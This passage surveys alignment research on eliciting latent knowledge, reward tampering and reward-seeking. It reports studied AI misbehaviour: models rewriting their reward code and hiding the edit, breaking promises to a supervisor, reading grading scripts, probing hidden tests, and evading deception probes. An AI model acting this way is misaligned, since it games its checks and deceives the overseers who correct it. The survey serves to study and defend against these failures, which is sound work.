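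### A diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) consider a case where the variable clearly refers to something and the agent's model clearly represents it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, their report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI operates the complicated machinery of a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a camera recording and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out actions whose videos look good.

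Some of these actions might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To predict that picture, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer confidently, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder cases.

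They describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, to infer what a person who saw them would believe.

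| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief carries it out in view of the camera | No | No | Yes |
| A thief visibly tapes a photograph over the lens | No | No | Yes |
| A thief alters the camera signal in a way no person could detect | No | Yes | No |

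The two reporters give the same answers throughout the training data, so their training error is the same. Any labelling mistakes people make favour the human simulator, just as the mislabelled strawberries favoured the wrong candidate. Searching for a mapping between the two models doesn't exclude the human simulator either, because, as *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains, it is itself a mapping that translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else by human inference.

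Christiano and colleagues try three ways of collecting better data, and find a counterexample to each:

- **A person operates the vault and labels the results.** The operator might exploit one of a hundred software flaws, which an observer would overlook. But a reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would also give the right answers. It would still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows.
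- **AI assistants help people to understand more.** Training a network to predict may cost less than producing explanations that people can follow, so the predictor could still know things that people and their assistants do not.
- **People adopt the model that predicts best.** An automated search could find a better model for people to reason with. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", so people can't use it to answer the question.

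In each case, a reporter that relies on human understanding can fit all the data, but this does not prove that training would produce one. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they find a single plausible failure. They also think direct translation might be the most natural thing for a network to learn. Their argument shows that people's judgements alone cannot determine which reporter they have trained, and that something else, such as a preference for one kind of computation, has to favour the translator.

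One entry in a contest that ARC ran afterwards tried to supply this preference. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes two worlds that produce identical videos, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen and the camera hacked. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so the entry proposed rewarding reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. Sensitivity alone is not enough, because a reporter whose answers varied with an irrelevant hidden fact, such as the temperature inside a wall, would also distinguish the two worlds.

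ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* instead proposes detecting when the model reaches its usual prediction in an unusual way. ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* poses a separate toy problem on a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. A glider is a pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Scientists see only the readings from two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal, so a glider that passes the first can produce the same readings at the second 100 steps later. The scientists use the idea of a glider to explain why the readings match. Finding gliders in a model that simulates every cell is a small version of finding the diamond in the predictor.

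### When two models must share a variable

A variable that explains why separate parts of the world agree may be easier to translate than others. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a result of this kind for two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but may use different latent variables to do so. The latent variable in each model must satisfy a condition they call mediation, which means that it accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so that *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent once we know it.

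Alice wants a guarantee that her variable Λ is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. She has it exactly when Λ also satisfies a second condition, redundancy, which means that either part is enough to determine Λ:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂).

A variable that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. Redundancy is necessary because Bob might use *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his variable, so Alice's variable has to be a function of each. It is sufficient because Bob's variable must contain any information present in both parts, including Λ.

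The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. We can estimate it from either of two separate portions of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion adds almost nothing to what we know about the other. "Diamond" looks promising by the same standard, since we can examine either half of a stone to learn what the other half is made of.

The theorem also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias. The batches almost always have the same majority, heads or tails, so knowing the second leaves an average of only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

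This is progress on the pointers problem, because it identifies variables that a better model meeting the conditions cannot discard. But many pairs of observables have no natural latent, and the theorem gives no method for finding one inside a neural network. It also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, which the believer in ghosts and a better-informed AI may not do. And because each part must reveal a natural latent, the guarantee does not cover a variable that only one part reveals, or neither.

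### Differences that no experiment would reveal

Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what an agent can learn to maximise if it never receives its reward as a signal. One example shows that some hidden rewards are unlearnable. An agent has two actions, one leading to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. It can never learn which is which, because it always receives the same blank observation. If the starting state is worth 1/2 and the discount factor is 0.9, an agent that knew the right action would collect 0.5 + 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9.5. An agent that considers both possibilities equally likely can expect only 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, whatever it does.

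Kosoy avoids this by changing what counts as a state. An instrumental state consists of the probabilities of all future observations under every possible course of action. Two conditions of the world that would give the same results in every experiment are therefore the same instrumental state, even if a model labels them differently. An admissible reward function assigns a number to each instrumental state. It is affine, so a 50–50 mixture of two states is worth the average of their values. It is also continuous, as Wyeth and Hutter require of utility functions, so the distant future has little effect on the reward.

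Admissible reward functions are exactly the ones an agent could measure. Kosoy proves that for every such function there is an experiment that is certain to end and whose average score equals the reward of the state in which it began. Conversely, if an experiment is certain to end and its scores are bounded, its average score defines an admissible reward function. The agent need not keep measuring. In one example, it can shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box, but opening the shutter to look at them sets off machinery that ruins them. The agent should look occasionally to learn which levers work, and otherwise keep the shutter closed.

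The rewards depend only on predictions about experiments, so they apply to any model that makes such predictions, and the agent has no ontological crisis. The designers still have to choose the experiment. If it is only looking through the camera, a picture of an apricot taped to the lens scores as well as a real one. A better experiment would move the camera or cut the fruit open.

| Difference | What would reveal it | Can an admissible reward depend on it? |
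|---|---|---|
| An apricot or a picture of one | Moving the camera | Yes |
| Whether a stranger abroad is happy | Travelling there and asking | Yes |
| A real sandwich or a permanent, perfect virtual world | Nothing | No |
| Whether someone who vanished long ago had a happy life, if no trace remains | Nothing | No |
| Whether a person survives after the agent's destruction | Nothing the agent could observe | No |

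Wentworth's claim that people value things they will never know about is therefore partly compatible with Kosoy's restriction. The stranger's happiness is admissible because the agent could check it, even if it never does. The person who vanished is a conflict, since people do care about such cases. An agent with a state-based utility function can care about them too, provided its model keeps track of them. It could reject the virtual world because it remembers entering it. Kosoy allows for this with "semi-instrumental" rewards, which also depend on the history. But for any prior and any policy, some semi-instrumental reward makes that policy optimal, much as Dewey found for utility functions over histories.

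Kosoy's guarantee limits the agent's regret when it sees every state but doesn't know what the states mean. For example, a robot sorting balls by weight can see which are gold and which are silver, but doesn't know which metal is heavier. The learning method picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probability, acts on it for a while, then pauses to run the reward experiment. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the average regret per step falls to zero, roughly in proportion to the cube root of 1 − γ. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, planning a thousand times further ahead cuts the bound tenfold. When rewards are visible, the corresponding bound uses a square root, so the same change cuts it about 32-fold. The bound increases with the length of the experiment and the complexity of the possible reward functions, and it assumes that the agent cannot make irreversible mistakes.

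Death breaks this last assumption and also limits which goals the agent can have. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a bodyguard robot that could save a person by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot receives one fixed observation forever after its destruction, every world in which it is dead is the same instrumental state and has the same reward, so the robot cannot prefer a death that saves the person to one that does not. The paper suggests letting "dead" states have different rewards and having the agent rely on an outside adviser about them, but leaves the proof for later work.

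### Plans that look good because the model is wrong

An agent may have the right goal, locate it correctly in its model and still do badly, because it chooses plans by their estimated value. A plan can have a high estimate because it is good or because the model overrates it, and a search for the highest estimate finds both kinds of plan.

Suppose the apricot agent knows one reliable way to place an apricot, which works 90% of the time, and the model correctly rates it at 0.9. The agent can also consider untested plans, such as throwing the apricot from across the room, each of which would work 50% of the time. The model has an independent 1% chance of rating each untested plan at 0.95, and otherwise rates it correctly. If at least one plan is overrated, the agent picks an overrated plan, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ when there are *n* untested plans.

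| Untested plans considered | Chance of picking an overrated plan | Average success the agent expects | Average success it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | Almost 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

As the agent considers more plans, it expects better results but gets worse ones. It has not tampered with the camera, the utility function or the model. It picks the throw because it expects an apricot to land on the plate, and it would drop the plan if somebody corrected the model, whereas an agent that had forged its reward would carry on after learning that the plate was empty. Proofs that an agent has no incentive to tamper therefore do not protect against this failure.

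An agent that knew how its model erred would treat every 0.95 in the example as 0.5, since each one is a mistake. Hibbard's agent cannot do this while it plans with its single best model as if that model were certain. Choosing at random among the highest-rated plans can limit the damage from corrupt rewards, but it doesn't help here because about ten of 1,000 untested plans are overrated, and they outnumber the one good plan.

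Richens and colleagues show that agents need increasingly accurate models to perform better or achieve more complex goals, so a more capable agent should make fewer errors. But it can also search more plans, which can offset the lower error rate. If the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% while the number of untested plans rises from 100 to 1,000, the chance of picking an overrated plan stays at about 63%.

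Experience corrects some of these errors, but only those with visible results. When a thrown apricot misses, the agent can see that the plate is empty. But if the agent's model of the vault predicts that a plan will leave the diamond in place, and the plan instead swaps it for a perfect copy, the camera will show the agent what it expected to see.

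## What experiments show about agents that can tamper

The arguments about tampering predict an agent's behavior from a known utility function. Nobody writes a utility function into a trained neural network, so the arguments may not apply to trained systems. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues in the forum essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning need not produce agents that want reward. Reward is a number that the training algorithm uses to adjust the network, making the computations that led to the reward more likely to recur. The goals the network ends up pursuing depend on what those computations were about.

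Turner describes a robot whose trainer presses a button when it puts trash in a bin. While the robot works, its computations concern trash and bins, so the button strengthens those computations. Later the robot may understand that the button controls its training. It can then predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button more often, but its motives all concern trash, so this prediction gives it no reason to press the button. Similarly, an apricot agent that has only earned reward by moving fruit might fully understand the reward cable and still leave it alone.

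Turner objects that training on reward does not by itself produce an agent that maximises reward. This does not affect Ring and Orseau's argument, because their agent maximises reward by definition. The usual reply to Turner is that training may still favour systems that pursue reward, if pursuing it is a good way to get it.

### How a trait spreads through training

Many language models are now trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each one relative to the group's average. Answers that score above the average become more likely. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how a behaviour spreads under GRPO. If a fraction π of the answers show the behaviour, and their average relative score is *Ā*, the behaviour gains weight in proportion to π · *Ā* with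 each batch.

Suppose answers with the behaviour score *g* standard deviations higher than the others. Relative scores average to zero within a group, so *Ā* is *g*(1 − π) for answers with the behaviour and −*g*π for the rest. The log-odds of the behaviour, log(π/(1 − π)), then grow in proportion to

*g* · π · (1 − π).

For a given *g*, the log-odds of a behaviour found in 1% of answers rise about 25 times more slowly than those of a behaviour found in half of them. A behaviour that never occurs cannot become more common. This supports part of Turner's objection, since training cannot reinforce thoughts about the button in a robot that never has them. But if a few answers already involve reasoning about the grader, and they score better than the rest, such reasoning will become more common even though nobody intended to reward it.

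*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a simulation where reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action. A trait that doesn't affect the reward becomes more common if it correlates positively with that quality and less common if it correlates negatively.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, models how reasoning about the grader, or reward-seeking, competes with skills that earn reward directly. In a single training environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more effective and the direct skill improves slowly, or if reward-seeking improves fast enough to catch up. Adding environments can favor reward-seeking. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes and each environment needs its own skill. With 10 environments, each skill gets 1,000 episodes of practice, but with 1,000 environments it gets only 10. Reward-seeking could apply in every environment and get practice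 from all 10,000 episodes.

In the post's simulations, reward-seeking was more likely to dominate when training was more varied, and it needed more variety if it was rarer at the start. This holds if reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers between environments at least as well as the direct skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including that improving at a task directly doesn't help a reward-seeker with the same task. A commenter adds that context-specific motives might make the best strategies easier to find and learn.

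Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that people who worry specifically about AIs that care about reward overlook similar motivations that are at least as plausible.

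### Teaching a model what its grader wants

A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that does what its developers intend will behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. They differ only when it doesn't, just as an agent that pursues the reward and one that pursues the apricot differ only when the reward and the apricot are separated. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two kinds of model by changing what a model believes about its grader. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

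The researchers trained the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks, that presented the grader's preference as fact. They did this instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it was being tested. The documents described only what somebody rewards or prefers, never how an AI behaves, so the model could not learn the behaviour by imitating them.

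A belief about the grader alone would not be enough. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favour it too, and adopted it. The final documents therefore set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants style *f* and the users want the opposite style, and a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

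(rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the users want *f*).

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the difference in log-odds rather than in rates, because a rate near 0 or 1 has little room to move.

They applied the method to four checkpoints, saved copies from successive stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The run aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They used three pairs of coding styles, such as single or double quotation marks, and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Combining the three style pairs with the six pairings of parties, in two versions each, gave 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint.

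The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoint in all three pairings that included the grader. The gaps in the other three pairings changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had only become better at absorbing documents, all six gaps should have grown. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about breaking promises, but smaller and less certain on two other evaluations that Højmark and colleagues examined closely.

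Another test replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken, grader rewards completion | Promises broken, grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
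|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before it had seen any documents, so the documents about completion hardly changed its behaviour. The documents about a grader that rewards honesty made it keep most of its promises, even though the leadership in that version wanted the task finished. In both versions, its honesty matched what the grader rewarded. A second evaluation, where the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying reports, gave a similar result.

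### How far the o3 result goes

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known aims. They trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. On the other three evaluations, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to a bias in the original model and to weak training.

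Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two further models that had learned to pass coding tests by changing the test files. For gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on one coding style. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose less, from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had separately judged that Kimi learned the cheating less thoroughly.

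The evidence of a rising trend comes from one training run of one family of models. Its tasks were mostly short, and the checkpoints were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The study did not vary how diverse the training was, so it does not test Apollo Research's prediction.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not replicate. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking. However, Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. The failed replication is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning has this effect, but it does not refute the o3 result.

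These findings weaken Turner's objection without refuting it. Turner said that a trained system need not value reward, and Olmo may be an example. The o3 checkpoints show that training can make a system's behaviour depend heavily on what it thinks its grader wants. But the method does not distinguish between a system that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that values it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

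### From pleasing the grader to altering it

A model that chooses single quotation marks to score well with its grader has an incentive that could lead to tampering, but it hasn't tampered with anything. A test of tampering must also give the model a way to tamper. Everitt and Hutter's toy experiment on value reinforcement learning did this by offering the agent a short list of delusion functions. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform where tampering is a physical act in a simulated world.

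Most simulated environments deliver reward to the learning algorithm through a channel that the agent cannot affect. In the REALab platform, feedback passes through objects in the same three-dimensional world as the task. The positions of blocks represent the feedback's value, so an agent that pushes the blocks changes the feedback the algorithm receives. Kumar and colleagues pair the platform with a formal model in which the agent learns only from feedback that its actions may have corrupted, while the designers judge it by the uncorrupted task. They intended REALab as a basic test for an agent design to pass before anyone relies on it.

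Researchers have since moved from blocks to language models, whose graders are often files or programs that the model can reach. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained a model on increasingly serious ways to game its reward, starting with flattery. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward, which it had never had in training. The model altered its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also tried to hide the change. A model without this training never altered its reward in 100,000 trials. Tampering was rare, but the experiment shows that a model trained to game its reward in other ways can go on to change the reward function itself.

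More recent models investigate their graders even without a special curriculum. Højmark and colleagues report that o3 checkpoints searched for and read grading scripts in up to a third of samples on some evaluations. They also cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Both behaviours are ways of learning what the grader checks without altering the grader to change its verdict.

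Evidence from inside a model is more direct. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model represents easily exploited environments differently from others, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less training reward. Some of its reward had therefore depended on representing the grader, as the reply to Turner predicts.

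### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used REALab to test decoupled approval, a remedy for tampering. In approval-based training, a supervisor rates each action by how good it seems, including its long-term effects. If an action corrupts its own rating, training reinforces the corruption. Decoupled approval separates the action taken from the action rated by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor rates the other. Like the decoupled feedback that Everitt and colleagues proposed for corrupted rewards, this gives the agent information about something other than its present situation.

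Suppose the apricot agent fetches fruit half the time and tampers half the time. The supervisor's honest rating is 1 for fetching and 0 for tampering. The table gives the average rating that each action receives under three kinds of corruption:

| Effect of tampering on the ratings | Ordinary approval: fetch, tamper | Decoupled approval: fetch, tamper |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to any rating | 1, 10 | 6, 5 |
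| Fixes every rating at 10 | 1, 10 | 5.5, 5 |
| Gives tampering 10 and fetching 0 | 1, 10 | 0.5, 5 |

In the first row, half the decoupled ratings arrive while the agent is tampering, so both actions gain 5 on average and fetching still leads by 1. In the second row, tampering erases half of the honest ratings, but the other half still favour fetching. Decoupling fails in the third row because the corruption depends on which action the supervisor is rating. Uesato and colleagues prove that their method keeps the agent's incentives aligned for a broad class of corruptions, but not all. In REALab, standard agents learned to tamper with the blocks, while agents trained with decoupled approval mostly kept to the task.

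The method is demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge an action from its description before seeing any results. The same is true of MONA, the later design that optimises only the present step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA in a gridworld where the designers want the agent to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode once it detects a box there. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push in others. The MONA agent did not, because blocking the camera leads to more reward only several steps later.

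### When every measurement agrees

The experiments so far try to prevent tampering. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) instead ask whether designers can recognise it afterwards. This is the closest existing test of the apricot problem. Several measurements, analogous to the camera, the scale and the person with the button, are supposed to show whether an outcome occurred. In some examples all of them report success, and the task is to tell real successes from cases where something has manipulated every measurement.

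Roger and colleagues built four text datasets to test methods for detecting tampering. One consists of computer programs with test results, where a program may solve the problem or only appear to. Another is modelled on the diamond in the vault. A language model learns to predict the measurements from the text. Designers also have a trusted set of easier examples without tampering, but they have no correct labels for the harder examples, so a detector has to use what the model has learned about why the measurements came out as they did.

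For the apricot agent, the trusted set might be apricots that the designers placed themselves. A detector trained only on these could learn either "apricot on the plate" or "all three measurements positive", because the two never differ in the trusted set. The same ambiguity allows a reporter in ARC's vault to describe what a person would believe instead of what happened. Roger and colleagues know the true outcome of the hard examples in the benchmark, so they can score the detector's answers to test which of the two it learned.

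The best detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of the collections but left considerable room for improvement. This is encouraging because the worst-case arguments about the vault allowed for every detector to fail. But the tampered examples came from the people who built the collections, not from an agent trying to defeat the detectors. An agent that gained from tampering might find cases that look more like real successes.

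In a follow-up post later in 2023, Redwood researchers described measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation, the study of how well a capable model can learn from supervision weaker than itself. The connection lets researchers draw on other methods for getting a model to report what it knows. It also shows an advantage of the benchmark, which is that the designers know which part of their supervision is trustworthy.

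### Rewards read from a model's internal state

The belief-based design removes the incentive to tamper with inputs by scoring what the agent believes about the world. Some working systems compute reward from an internal state. The clearest case is Dreamer, a family of agents that learn a world model and train on its predictions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner et al., 2023) describes the third version.

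Dreamer compresses its percepts into a latent state, a list of numbers that summarises what it has seen. The world model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action, and a separate part of the network predicts the reward from the latent state. The agent then improves its behaviour on imagined sequences, using predicted rewards instead of real ones.

Dreamer's design resembles Hibbard's two steps of learning a model and computing utility from its states, but Dreamer's reward predictor learns from the observed reward. If the agent once finds that tampering brings a reward of 1, the predictor learns to assign 1 to latent states in which the agent has tampered. The agent can then use its model to plan how to reach those states. Dreamer has in effect learned Everitt and Hutter's counterexample, the function that gives each state whatever reward the agent will observe there.

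Training also changes the latent state from which Dreamer predicts reward. This state has to help predict both observations and rewards, and it changes as the agent's behaviour brings in new data. Improving the behaviour doesn't directly alter the world model, so the agent isn't trained to imagine better rewards by distorting its model. The reward predictor keeps learning alongside the model, so the two stay consistent when the encoding changes. The retrained apricot agent lacked this safeguard, but Dreamer gets it only by tying its reward to the reward signal, a dependence that state-based utility was meant to remove.

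Researchers can compute a reward for a language model from activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. A probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, estimates a property such as whether the model represents its own text as true. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad and colleagues, 2026) used probes to train the language model Gemma 3 12B to correct doubtful claims, and the resulting model was 58% less likely to hallucinate. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so training could not change the representation behind the reward. But this makes the frozen copy a separate evaluator, and the trained model could in principle learn to write text that misleads it.

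If a probe reads the model being trained, training can change the representation that the probe relies on. *RL-Obfuscation* (Gupta and Jenner, 2025) tested this by rewarding language models for evading probes while keeping their outward behaviour the same. Probes that judged each token separately were highly vulnerable, and the models learned to give some tokens different internal representations. Probes that judged the whole answer were much harder to evade.

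*The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque and colleagues, 2026) tested a more natural case, in which models could pass coding tests by cheating but were penalised when a probe detected deception. Some models became honest, but others learned to justify the cheating in ways the probe did not flag. In others, the activations changed until the probe no longer detected deception. This drift occurred with or without the penalty, so ordinary reinforcement learning caused it. Combining a strong penalty with a strong constraint on how far the model could move from its starting point produced honest models.

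None of these systems fully tests the belief-based design. The design needs the agent's belief about something outside itself, such as the plate, but the probes mostly read what a model represents about its own answers. The design also has the agent plan with its present model and ignore later changes to that model, a step these training methods lack. The experiments are still relevant to the requirement that the reward function keep interpreting the agent's beliefs correctly, because the drift in *The Obfuscation Atlas* could cause it to misinterpret them even when nothing rewarded the model for misleading the probe.
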